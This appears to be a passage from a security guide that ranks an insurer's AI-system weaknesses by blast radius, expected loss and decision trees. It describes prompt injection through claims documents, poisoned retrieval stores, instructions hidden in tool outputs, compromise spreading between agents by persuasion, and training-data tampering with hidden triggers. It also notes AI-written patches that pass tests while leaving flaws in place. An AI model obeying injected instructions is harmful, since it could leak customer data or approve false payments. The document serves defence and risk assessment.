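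F6's 60% equals about 7% a month. One Langflow decoy lasted eight days, which suggests a higher figure, but VulnCheck chose Langflow because attackers were already interested in it. The insurer could test its estimate by putting up a decoy notebook server in an isolated account and recording how soon someone runs code on it.

F3 (the over-broad role) and F5 (the disabled logs) have no separate estimates. An attacker can use the role only after taking over the server or the agent, so the chance of its misuse depends on F1 and F4. F5 has no estimate because disabled logs do not give an attacker access.

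If the four chances were independent, the insurer would have about a 74% chance of at least one successful attack in the year. Without F6, the chance would fall to about 35%, even though the notebook's account is empty.

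## Measuring the blast radius

F6, the open notebook server, is the weakness most likely to be exploited, but an attacker who got in would find only an empty test account. Measuring the blast radius means quantifying what an attacker could reach from each finding. CVSS's subsequent-system metrics and the AIVSS factors don't do this because neither lists the affected assets.

The usual method is to represent the system as a graph and search it. Makhija and Lagerström, in *Why (and how) Google Cloud is adding attack path simulation*, describe this as a common way to find an attacker's possible routes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in AI agent systems, describes methods that define an action's scope of impact as every resource the actor can access in a permission graph.

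### Searching the graph

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that connect them. Here the nodes are assets, such as a database, and identities, such as a service role. Each edge has a direction and a type.

| Edge | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|
| Can connect to | Agent to inference server |
| Can act as | Inference server to shared role |
| Can read | Shared role to customer database |
| Can write | Any identity in the account to training data |
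| Feeds into | Training data to the next model's weights |

The search has four steps:

1. Start at the node the finding compromises, and record whether the attacker can read it, alter it or control it.
2. Follow every edge that this level of control makes usable, and record the attacker's control over the node at the other end.
3. Repeat from there until the search finds no new node and no greater control over an old one.
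4. Add up the values of the assets reached, counting each asset once.

If R(f) is the set of assets reached from finding f, and v(a) is the value of asset a, then:

Blast radius of f = sum of v(a) over every a in R(f)

Recording the level of control keeps the search from overstating the damage. An attacker who can only read the training data can copy it but can't influence the next model, so they can't use the "feeds into" edge. An attacker can use a "can connect to" edge only if the far end has a second weakness, such as a missing password. Identities matter only for the edges that lead out of them.

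### Edges that AI systems add

In an ordinary web application, most edges come from network rules and permissions. An AI system also has edges that depend on what a model learns or reads, so no permission file lists them.

Harm passes along the edge from training data to a model only when the organisation retrains the model. Someone who alters the insurer's records today gains nothing until the next version of the model goes live, which may be months away. The team should therefore total immediate and delayed reach separately. If the team discovers the tampering before retraining, it can restore a clean copy of the data and prevent the delayed harm. After retraining, the harm can spread from the model to every application that uses it.

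In a graph of the system, each document an agent can search has an edge to the agent, so anyone who can write to the document store can reach the agent through it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes one such attack, in which an attacker gets a malicious document into the store, the agent retrieves it, and the model generates an unsafe action.

It can be hard to work out who has write access. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026) describes a production system whose agents look up facts about a company's code in a database of about 42 million nodes. The agents' tools connect through a shared session that doesn't enforce individual users' permissions, so any authenticated session can write to the database. An accurate graph needs a "can write" edge from every authenticated user to the database, whatever access administrators intended each user to have.

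Edges between an agent and its tools run in both directions, because the model reads what the tools return. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a community-run server that offers many agents a translation service or a market data feed. An attacker who takes over the server can hide instructions in otherwise correct answers. When an agent summarises such an answer for an agent at a partner organisation, the summary can include the hidden instructions.

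Agents can also compromise one another through shared credentials or by persuasion. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models these routes as two separate networks. On the technical network, a compromise passes along each link with probability q. On the second, a compromised agent persuades a neighbour with probability p to take the harmful action, and the neighbour does so using its own legitimate permissions.

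If agents have on average c technical links and d persuasion links, a compromised agent passes the compromise on to about cq + dp others, where q is the chance that it spreads across a given technical link and p is the chance for a persuasion link. In a large fleet, the spread usually dies out if that sum is below 1, and can reach a large share of the agents if it is above 1. With four technical links, eight persuasion links and a 10% chance of spreading across each, the sum is 1.2. A team that mapped only the technical links would get 0.4 and wrongly expect the spread to stop.

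Narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another can help contain a compromised agent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives every resource a blast-radius contribution between 0 and 1, and every agent a budget. An agent's maximum blast radius is the set of resources that it has permission to use and that fit within its remaining budget. If permissions and budgets never grow along the chain, a sub-agent's maximum can't exceed that of the agent that called it. This guarantee covers only permissions passed down the chain, so a compromised sub-agent could still send persuasive text back up to an agent with wider permissions.

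### What an attacker reaches from each finding

Suppose the insurer's team assigns these values: customer database 10, payments 9, model weights 6, training data 5, vector store 4, and test notebook 1. The training data is a copy of past claims from the customer database, so reading it exposes no additional data, and its value of 5 covers only tampering.

| Finding | Reached at once | Reached after retraining | Total |
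|---|---|---|---|
| F1, flaw in the inference server | Customer database, payments, weights, vector store | Nothing more | 29 |
| F2, writable training data | Training data | Next model's weights, payments | 20 |
| F4, prompt injection in claims | Customer database, payments, weights, vector store | Nothing more | 29 |
| F6, open notebook server | Test notebook | Nothing more | 1 |

F1 and F4 expose the same assets because the server and the agent share a role. An intruder on the server can copy the weights from the server's memory and use the role to reach the other assets. An instruction injected into the agent could use the role to reach all four assets, including the bucket that stores the weights.

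For F2, 15 of the 20 points are delayed. A model trained on false records may approve claims it should refuse, which is how the attacker reaches payments. The model wouldn't normally hand over the customer database, so the search doesn't follow the agent's other edges. If the attacker could plant a hidden trigger that made the model obey instructions, those edges would become usable and F2 would reach 34 points.

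The totals for F1 and F4 are calculated as if the team had closed the bucket in F2. While the bucket is open, every identity, including the shared role, can write to it, and this could raise both totals to 34.

F3 has no total because attackers can't get in through the over-broad role, but narrowing the role reduces the reach of other findings. If the team limits it to the vector store and payments, which is enough as long as the store holds the policy terms, F4 falls from 29 to 13. F1 falls only to 19 because the server still holds the weights. Giving the server its own role, with no access to payments or the vector store, would cut F1 to 6.

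F5 adds no reach either. Without logs of prompts and tool calls, the team would take longer to discover an attack through F4, giving the attacker time to make more payments. Turning the logs on wouldn't reveal tampering through F2, because writing to a bucket involves neither a prompt nor an agent's tool.

### Weighting edges and limiting paths

The basic search treats every usable edge as one an attacker is certain to cross. To account for difficulty, the team can assign each edge the probability that an attacker at one end reaches the other. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of completing it. The team can then calculate the expected reach by multiplying each asset's value by the chance of reaching it and adding up the results.

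If several paths lead to the same asset, the simplest rule is to use the most probable one. A standard shortest-path algorithm can find it if each edge's length is −ln p, where p is the edge's probability, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. The probabilities below are invented.

| Asset | Value | Chance from F1 | Chance from F4 | Chance from F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
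| Customer database | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Payments | 9 | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Weights | 6 | 100% | 10% | 50% |
| Training data | 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Vector store | 4 | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Expected reach | | 25.8 | 15.7 | 9.8 |

F1 and F4 no longer tie, because someone who can run commands on the server can use the role's credentials for anything the role allows, while an injected instruction works only through the agent's tools. The percentages assume the first step has succeeded. The injection's 12% success rate belongs in the likelihood estimate, and including it here would count it twice.

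Another variant stops the search after a set number of edges. *MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting tampering with an agent's memory, does this and reports the share of all components reached. Without a limit, F1 reaches four of the insurer's six assets (67%) and F6 reaches one (17%). Using the share requires no asset values, but it scores F6, which reaches only the empty notebook, a quarter as high as F1.

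Limiting the number of edges can also leave out delayed effects. The path from F2 to payments runs through the weights and the agent, so it has three edges. Stopping after two would cut F2's blast radius from 20 to 11 and leave F1's at 29.

### How Google Cloud scores attack paths

Google Cloud's *Attack exposure scores and attack paths* explains how the company's Security Command Center simulates attacks on a customer's cloud. The software builds a graph from the customer's settings, permissions and known weaknesses. A simulated attacker starts on the public internet and tries known techniques, such as using leaked credentials, to reach resources that the customer has marked as high-value. The simulations run about every six hours on a model of the environment, so they don't touch live systems.

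The customer gives each high-value resource a priority of 10, 5 or 1. In outline, the scores are:

Resource score = share of simulated attacks that succeed × priority

Finding score = the same result × number of high-value resources the finding exposes

A priority-10 database that the attacker reaches in 40% of simulations scores 4. A finding that exposes three such databases scores 12. Resource scores stop at 10, but finding scores have no fixed upper limit.

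The simulations cover several resource types from Vertex AI, Google's service for building models. These include datasets, models and training pipelines. Until a customer chooses its own high-value resources, Google uses a default set. That set includes models but not training pipelines, and it includes datasets only if Google's data-discovery service has found sensitive data in them.

Google warns that a score of 0 doesn't mean there is no risk. The simulations leave out insiders, unknown flaws, third-party infrastructure and software flaws with no known exploitation. They include at most 1,000 high-value resources from each cloud provider.

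If the insurer used this product, F6 would score 0 unless someone marked a resource in the test account as high-value. F4 would have no score, because the simulations use only weaknesses that Google's product has detected. The simulations would also miss a disgruntled employee who tampered with the training data through F2.

Microsoft Defender for Cloud is narrower, reporting only attack paths that begin outside the organisation and lead to business-critical assets. It used to include less probable paths, which Microsoft says sometimes distracted teams from urgent threats. The change gives teams fewer paths to review, but the tool would omit F1 unless it also found a way into the internal network.

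### Separating exposure from context

Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, treat blast radius as one of several adjustments to a score. The researchers, who work at the security company Sola Security, score assets rather than findings. They calculate how exposed an asset is and then adjust the result for how much the asset matters:

Score = base exposure × context multiplier, up to a maximum of 1

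An asset's base exposure is the higher of two numbers, with a small minimum for assets that have little evidence against them. The first number combines the severities of the asset's misconfigurations, with each additional one adding less, up to a cap. The second is 1 − e^(−n/τ), where n is the number of attack paths ending at the asset and τ controls how quickly the result rises with n. Adding the two numbers could count the same problem twice, because a misconfiguration and an attack path may both describe it.

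The multiplier combines how unusual the asset's configuration is, its blast radius, its importance to the business and the sensitivity of its data. In the baseline setting it ranges from 0.8 to 1.2, so context can adjust a score but can't make an unexposed asset score high.

In the researchers' example, anyone can write to a storage bucket, and each upload starts a program. A single attack path gives the bucket a base exposure of 0.81, and a multiplier of 1.14 raises this to a final score of 0.925, which is in their critical band. However, the example sets τ to 0.6, while the baseline in their experiments is 7. With τ at 7, one path contributes only 0.13, so the misconfigurations determine the base exposure and the bucket scores 0.74, which is medium.

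In this example, reducing the blast radius from 0.70 to 0 lowers the score only from 0.925 to 0.88. The business measure can have a much larger effect. Under the published formulas, the label "production" alone gives an asset the maximum multiplier, even if compromising it would affect nothing else.

Engelberg and colleagues tested the method on a snapshot of one organisation's 131,625 resources, of which 39,304 had at least one risk signal. Only 8 had an attack path, so the experiments provide little evidence about the part of the formula that uses attack paths.

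An AI model adjusted the severity of misconfigurations based on their context. Under the baseline weights, the share of adjusted resources in the low band fell from 84% to 35%, while 53% moved into the informational band. In a separate test, the strongest context setting put 1.1% of resources in the critical band, up from none before the adjustment.

These results show that the formula behaves as its designers intended. The researchers set the weights by hand and had no record of real incidents, so they couldn't test whether attackers are more likely to compromise assets with higher scores.

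A follow-up study, *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026), provides stronger evidence that teams need to look beyond the flagged resource. An AI agent reassessed 9,967 findings that two commercial platforms had rated high, lowering 58.5% of the ratings and raising 16.6%. Of the changed ratings that the researchers could trace, 49% depended on evidence outside the flagged resource, including 19.2% that depended on another product's data.

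For 62 of 138 vendor rules, the agent raised the ratings of some findings and lowered those of others, so vendors couldn't correct the ratings just by changing each rule's default label. Checks of live cloud accounts confirmed 99.4% of the facts that decided the new ratings, counting only the facts they could settle. The share is 81.8% if every unchecked fact counts as wrong. The checks did not test whether the ratings themselves were right.

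### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

In August 2025, attackers stole data from many companies at once through the connections of Drift, a chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft provides for its customers' websites. Many customers had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep sales records and support cases. The connection uses an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act in another without logging in again.

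Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers had gained access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June. They then entered Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens. CyberScoop pointed out that when Salesloft described the attack in September, it didn't explain how the attackers got into either system or why it kept the tokens in that environment.

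*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the theft of Salesforce data to between 8 and 18 August. CyberScoop quotes Larsen, a Google analyst, as saying Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

SlashID's *Access tokens strike again, the Salesloft Drift breach* (2025) lists the permissions that Drift requested in Salesforce:

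| Salesforce records | Drift's permissions |
|---|---|
| Accounts, campaigns, opportunities | Read, view all |
| Cases, contacts, leads | Read, view all, create, edit |

Drift needed some of this access to record leads and contacts from its chats. Access to every support case was especially dangerous, because people paste passwords and keys into support messages. The attackers searched the stolen data for passwords, Amazon access keys and tokens for the data service Snowflake. One victim, Cloudflare (2025), found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen support cases. It replaced the tokens and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

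SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) uses the breach to distinguish an access graph from an attack graph. An access graph might record that a developer can read a code repository. An attack graph also records that the repository contains a cloud key, so anyone who can read the repository can take over a cloud identity.

SpecterOps, which sells software for mapping attack paths, says it filled gaps in the public account with informed speculation. Its simplified path runs from a GitHub user to an Amazon role, then to a Salesforce user and a Salesforce record. A search limited to two edges would have stopped before reaching any customer data.

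The damage can be smaller than the attackers' reach. At Cloudflare, the attackers counted the accounts, contacts and users but took only the text of support cases, without attachments. They also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They couldn't use those tokens to open other accounts at the same companies.

The attackers tried to hide the theft by deleting their query jobs, but Cloudflare reconstructed what had happened from other logs that survived. With F5 open, the insurer couldn't do the same for its claims agent.

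### What the graph can miss

A search can't reach an asset that is missing from the graph, so the asset inventory that the European AI security standard requires is useful here too. A search also misses data held in another tool, as the 19.2% in Goldberg and Engelberg's study suggests. Their AI agent doesn't treat an empty query result as evidence of safety, because the data may never have been collected. The insurer should likewise distinguish "no path found" from "not scanned".

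Unused permissions can lead the team to understate or overstate the blast radius. If the team builds its graph from activity logs, it will miss permissions that the agent has never used but an attacker could use immediately. If it builds the graph from written policies, it may include access that another rule blocks. In Goldberg and Engelberg's study, an account-level block neutralised the problem in 3.0% of the re-graded findings whose facts they could check in the cloud. The team should start from the written policies, check for rules that block access, and remove permissions that nobody needs.

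Teams can easily overlook outside services when measuring blast radius. SpecterOps suggests that most Drift customers saw an approved Salesforce app and didn't realise that they had extended their trust to Salesloft's cloud. Google's simulations exclude third-party infrastructure and examine each cloud provider separately, so they wouldn't follow a key from one provider's cloud into another's. Microsoft includes OAuth apps in its attack paths and lets teams filter for the apps that appear in the most paths. A team without such a tool can add each supplier to the graph by hand, with edges to everything the supplier's token can reach. Since the team can't inspect the supplier's systems, it should assume that a breach there exposes the token.

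The asset values are also judgements. A single value per asset doesn't distinguish between kinds of harm. F1 lets an attacker copy the weights and F2 lets an attacker corrupt them, but both count as 6.

### Changing the asset values

The insurer can change its values and recalculate to see how much the order depends on them. The Google row below uses 10 for the customer database and payments, 1 for the notebook and 5 for everything else.

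| Values | F1 | F4 | F2 | F6 | F1 with a narrower role | F4 with a narrower role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29 | 29 | 20 | 1 | 19 | 13 |
| Every asset worth 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Google's scale | 30 | 30 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 15 |
| Vector store raised to 6 | 31 | 31 | 20 | 1 | 21 | 15 |
| Training data raised to 15 | 29 | 29 | 30 | 1 | 19 | 13 |

F1 and F2 both reach the weights and payments, so those two values don't affect which ranks higher. F1 ranks higher as long as the customer database and vector store together are worth more than the training data, and the current values are 14 and 5. F1 would stay ahead even if any of the values were wrong by a factor of 1.6 in either direction. F4 reaches the same assets as F1, so it also stays ahead of F2.

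Once the team narrows the role, the order is much less certain. F2 has the highest total at 20, one point above F1. They differ only in that F2 reaches the training data, which has a value of 5, and F1 reaches the vector store, which has a value of 4. Raising the vector store to 6 puts F1 first again, and two of the other sets of values produce a tie, so the team should treat these two findings as equal. F4 ranks below both unless the vector store is worth more than the training data and weights combined. F6 would overtake F4 only if the empty notebook were worth more than 13, which is higher than the customer database's value.

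## Turning the scores into a queue of fixes

The insurer's team now has a severity score, a one-year chance of attack and a blast radius for four of its six findings. Teams usually set priorities from such evidence by fixing everything above a set score, multiplying likelihood by blast radius, or following a decision tree that ends in an action.

### A threshold on one score

A threshold is easy to use because a scanner can apply it and an auditor can check it. With a CVSS threshold of 9.0, the insurer would fix F1 and F6, which both score 9.3. It would fix F4, the prompt injection, only if the agent's tools also let it send customer data to an attacker, which would raise F4's score from 8.3 to 9.3.

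An AIVSS threshold of 9.0 would include F4 (9.2), but also the empty notebook in F6 (9.3). An EPSS threshold could select only F1, the one finding with a CVE number. F3, the over-broad role, stays near the bottom in every version because it does no harm by itself.

### Likelihood times blast radius

The second method estimates how much a team can expect to lose from each finding in a year:

Expected loss = one-year chance of a successful attack × value of the assets reached

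In *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) of Microsoft similarly advise teams to consider the likelihood of exploitation, exposure and potential blast radius when ranking vulnerabilities.

| Finding | One-year chance | Blast radius | Expected loss | After narrowing the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F4, prompt injection | 30% | 29 | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| F1, inference server | 5% | 29 | 1.45 | 0.95 |
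| F2, writable training data | 3% | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| F6, open notebook | 60% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

F3 has no row because it isn't an entry point, but fixing it by narrowing the role lowers the combined score of F1 and F4 from 10.15 to 4.85. That reduction of 5.3 points is twice what the team would get from patching F1, closing the bucket in F2 and shutting down F6 together. Only a complete fix for F4 would remove more, and no supplier offers one. The team should fix F3 first if the change is quick. If it had followed the scanner's labels, it would have started with F1 and F6.

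A team finds such cases by scoring fixes as well as findings. For each possible fix, it recalculates the whole table and notes how far the total falls.

### Objections to multiplying

Multiplying a CVSS score by the chance of attack doesn't give a meaningful priority, because CVSS scores rank severity rather than measure its amount. Suppose one flaw has a score of 8 and a 20% chance of attack, and another has a score of 4 and a 50% chance. The products are 1.6 and 2.0, so the second flaw comes first. Squaring both scores keeps the same order of severity, but the products become 12.8 and 8, so the first flaw comes first. The team can't tell from the severity ranking alone which result is right.

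The insurer's asset values avoid this problem only if the team means them as amounts, so that losing the customer database (10) is twice as bad as tampering with the training data (5). Putting a price on each point makes that claim easier to check. At €10,000 a point, the expected loss is €87,000 a year from F4 and €14,500 a year from F1. The finance department can then object if €100,000 seems too low for the loss of the database.

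Risk matrices, which sort likelihood and impact into bands, can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose the insurer scores likelihood as 1 below 10%, 2 from 10% to 50% and 3 above 50%, and blast radius as 1 below 10, 2 from 10 to 30 and 3 above 30. The empty notebook (F6) then gets 3 × 1 = 3 and the inference server (F1) gets 1 × 2 = 2, so the notebook ranks higher even though its expected loss is less than half the server's.

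The invented probabilities also look more exact than they are. If F4's probability could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, its expected loss is between 2.9 and 17.4. A range of 1% to 20% for F1 gives an expected loss of 0.3 to 5.8, which overlaps with F4's.

Defenders of the method can reply that a team has to choose an order anyway, and that written guesses are no worse than unwritten ones and can be tested. For example, F4 stays ahead of F1 unless the ratio between their likelihoods is wrong by a factor of six, and narrowing the role beats patching F1 as long as F4 is at least 1.2 times as likely as F1. The reply is convincing for the top of the insurer's list but not for the bottom, where F2 and F6 tie. With the path probabilities used earlier to calculate expected reach, F2 falls to 0.3 and the tie disappears.

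### SSVC's decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) uses a table instead of arithmetic. An analyst answers a few multiple-choice questions and looks up the combination of answers in the table, which the organisation has agreed in advance. CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment* gives an example for organisations that install other companies' patches.

| Decision point | What the analyst decides | Answers |
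|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Whether attackers use the flaw, or a method is publicly known | None, public proof of concept, active |
| System exposure | How easily attackers can reach the system | Small, controlled, open |
| Automatable | Whether attackers can reliably automate every step from finding a target to exploiting it | No, yes |
| Human impact | The harm to people's safety and to the organisation's essential work | Low, medium, high, very high |

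The table ends in one of four outcomes:

- **Defer:** do nothing at present.
- **Scheduled:** fix the flaw during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** fix it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** put all resources into the fix and pause normal operations if necessary.

"Defer" doesn't mean "never". CERT/CC's *What is SSVC?* suggests that many organisations will want to resolve deferred flaws in time, perhaps within 90 days.

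Of the 72 combinations, 7 lead to defer, 42 to scheduled, 20 to out-of-cycle and 3 to immediate. All three immediate combinations require active exploitation of a system that is open to a wide network. An organisation can change these priorities to suit its appetite for risk, and CERT/CC's *tree customization* allows two teams to give the same combination different priorities.

Suppose attack methods are publicly known for the insurer's findings F1, F2, F4 and F6. Human impact is medium for the first three, because an attack could force the insurer to stop paying claims, and low for F6, the notebook. All four findings are rated "scheduled". If the team counts attacks on other companies' open notebooks as active exploitation, F6 moves to "out-of-cycle", ahead of the injection that can pay out money. F3 and F5 don't fit this method because neither has a patch to install.

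### CISA's tree with deadlines

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) uses a smaller decision tree. US federal civilian agencies must follow the directive's deadlines from 7 December 2026. The tree branches on whether the system is publicly exposed, whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, whether attackers can automate the attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CISA publishes the last three answers for every CVE, so an agency only has to work out whether the system is exposed.

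CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations. F1 would get 60 days, because outsiders can't reach the server and CISA hasn't listed the flaw. F6 would get three days if the insurer put it through the same questions. The questions don't cover what the machine holds or what its identity can reach, so relying on the tree would repeat the scanner's mistake with the empty notebook.

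FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, has aligned its rules with the directive. Providers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless there is evidence otherwise. Providers may mitigate a flaw instead of fully fixing it if the mitigation makes the flaw unreachable from the internet or its exploitation impossible to automate.

### CERT/CC's draft table for AI agents

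CERT/CC's *AIVSS* adapts SSVC to agents. It keeps the exploitation question and adds two others. The first is how much the agent can do:

- A copilot works under human oversight and can't execute code.
- A specialist has significant autonomy within one domain and can use powerful tools.
- A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.

The second is systemic impact, which covers the importance and blast radius of everything the agent can affect.

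| Agent | Systemic impact | No known exploit | Public proof of concept | Active exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist | Contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist | Significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
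| Specialist | Critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover | Critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

Only one of the 27 combinations allows a team to defer, and eight require immediate action. In the general tree, three of 72 require immediate action. A public proof of concept changes the outcome for three of the nine kinds of system, while the start of real attacks changes it for eight.

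The last row is the hardest to defend, because the operator of a prime mover with critical impact would have to treat even a trivial flaw as an emergency. The flaw gets "immediate", which can mean pausing normal operations, even when nobody knows of an exploit. No question in the table covers how bad the flaw itself is. The first question concerns attackers, and CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* recommends assessing the agent's level for the whole system, not for each vulnerability.

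The insurer's claims agent counts as a specialist. Its systemic impact is critical as long as the role in F3 can read every database, because an attacker could cause a widespread data breach. F1, F2 and F4 are all out-of-cycle. Narrowing the role would lower the impact to significant, but with a public proof of concept the outcome would still be out-of-cycle. The table therefore doesn't reflect the benefit of this fix, which halves the team's expected loss. If a clerk also had to approve every action, the agent would count as a copilot and F4 would drop to scheduled.

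Teams shouldn't adopt the table as it stands. ahouseholder (2025) proposed it to CERT/CC's public code repository in November 2025, in *[WIP] AIVSS SSVC 0.1 draft*, and labelled it work in progress in January 2026. The page's introduction is a placeholder. The draft derives the agent's level from twelve factors, sorted into three smaller tables because a single table would need 3^12 (531,441) rows. Those factors include goal-driven planning, which OWASP dropped from AIVSS in version 0.8.

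### The insurer's order

| Finding | CVSS threshold of 9.0 | Expected loss | SSVC tree for patches | Draft table for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Fix | 1.45 | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| F2 | Leave | 0.6 | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| F3 | Leave | Fixing it removes 5.3 | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
| F4 | Leave, unless data can leak | 8.7 | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| F5 | Leave | None of its own | Doesn't fit | Doesn't fit |
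| F6 | Fix | 0.6 | Scheduled or out-of-cycle | No agent |

The trees set a deadline for each finding but leave most of the findings tied. A team can then use expected loss, which doesn't set deadlines, to order the findings within each group.

The order by expected loss is F3, F4, F1, and then F2 and F6 together, but the time each fix takes also matters. Shutting down the notebook in F6 removes 0.6 points and may take one minute. Narrowing the role removes 5.3 points, about nine times as much, so it should go first only if it takes less than nine times as long. If narrowing the role requires half a day of checking what the agent uses, someone should shut down the notebook first. If data scientists still rely on the notebook and need a week to move their work, narrowing the role should go first.

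F5 should also rank higher than its expected loss suggests. With logs of tool calls, the team can see which tables the agent uses, which helps them narrow the role safely, and may find past attacks through F4. But the team shouldn't spend weeks collecting logs before removing plainly unnecessary permissions.

F6 takes one minute to fix and the other findings take roughly the same time as each other, so the final order is F6, F3, F5, F4, F1, F2. The order matters a great deal when the list is so long that some findings wait for months, but it matters little if the team can finish within a week, because delaying F3 by a day adds only about 0.015 points of expected loss.

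### Choosing the fix

| Fix | Where it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Install a patch | F1 | The flaw returns if someone restores an old version |
| Remove a permission | F2, F3 | A job that relied on the permission may fail |
| Require human approval | F4 | Staff time, and approvals given by habit |
| Restore an earlier model | F2, after tampering | Requires a version trained before the tampering |
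| Retrain on clean data | F2, if no clean version exists | Slow, and the new model needs testing from the start |

For F1, the team should prefer the software maker's patch to one it generates with AI. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and both models rarely succeeded. Some patches passed the tests but left the cause in place. Six difficult flaws are a small sample, and newer models have since replaced both, but the result is a good reason to check AI-written patches against the original attack.

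F4 has no patch, so the team has to limit what a successful injection can do. Narrowing the role removes access to the customer database and the weights. A clerk's approval protects payments, and if clerks caught every false claim, F4's blast radius would fall from 13 to the 4 points for the vector store. They won't catch every one, especially if they see hundreds of genuine claims a day, so the insurer might require approval only for larger payments or unusual claims. OWASP also recommends having a way to stop an agent without relying on it to obey a command, which the insurer could do by revoking the agent's access to the payment system.

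Closing the bucket in F2 prevents further tampering but doesn't repair a model that the insurer has already trained on altered data. In that case the team must also find out when the tampering began and restore a model trained before that date. The older model may be worse at recognising recent kinds of fraud, so it is usually a stopgap until the team can retrain on clean data.

### Accepting the remaining risk

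Some risk from F4 will remain after every fix. When a flaw has no full remedy, CERT/CC says organisations can either mitigate it or accept the risk. The person who accepts it should be answerable for the loss and have the authority to stop the system. At the insurer, the head of claims could accept a certain amount in false payments, but more senior management should decide about risks to customer data. The engineer who would have to do the repair should not make the decision, because they have an interest in calling the risk acceptable.

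CISA's *Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC)* describes an older decision tree whose most urgent outcome, "Act", requires attention from supervisors and leadership. Managers can't review every finding in a long queue, but they can approve the decision table once and then review only the exceptions. FedRAMP's *vulnerability evaluation and reporting* (2026) discourages careless exceptions by warning that providers who recklessly dismiss flaws as unlikely to be exploitable put their certification at risk.

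Each acceptance needs a written record of what remains, who accepted it, when the decision expires and which changes would end it early.

### Checking that F4 is fixed

The team can confirm a patch by checking the version and repeating the attack. It is harder to confirm a fix for an injection that worked in 12 of 100 tests. If the true success rate after the fix is 3%, the team still has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of seeing no successes in 100 independent tests, so a clean result doesn't exclude a rate of about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 78% chance of getting at least one false claim past the agent.

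| Tests with no success | Highest rate not excluded | Chance of a success in 50 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 300 | 1% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

The testers should write new documents for the retest, because a filter may recognise the original 100 but miss the rewordings an attacker will try. They should also run genuine claims through the agent, since a filter that rejects everything would pass the security test.

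Testing the permissions gives a firmer result. The testers can assume the injection has succeeded and use the agent's identity to request an unapproved payment or try to read a customer table. If the role and the approval rule work, the systems behind the agent reject the request whatever input the model has received. This test needs a handful of attempts instead of thousands, but someone has to repeat it whenever the permissions change.

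### How much organisations fix

CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before, even though these are the flaws they have most reason to fix. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws. The two medians probably rest on different samples or definitions, but both are far longer than the three days CISA now allows for the most urgent cases.

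Software makers must write a patch before customers can install it, and they are falling behind as well. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its strongest models to search for flaws, and it keeps a public ledger of the results. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's analysis of the ledger as of 2 November. Without duplicates and withdrawn entries, 217 flaws (about 4%) are marked as fixed, 4,866 more have been reported to maintainers, and 193 have yet to be reported. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) adds that Anthropic's total count of findings grew by 11,813 in two months, while the number marked as fixed grew by 15.

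These figures understate how many findings have been fixed. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 reported findings, or 12%, as patched by maintainers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that this higher count includes every flaw for which a maintainer has published a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report. Many reports are also recent, so maintainers have had little time to act. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so each has an interest in its own count. Even by the higher count, most reported findings remain unpatched.

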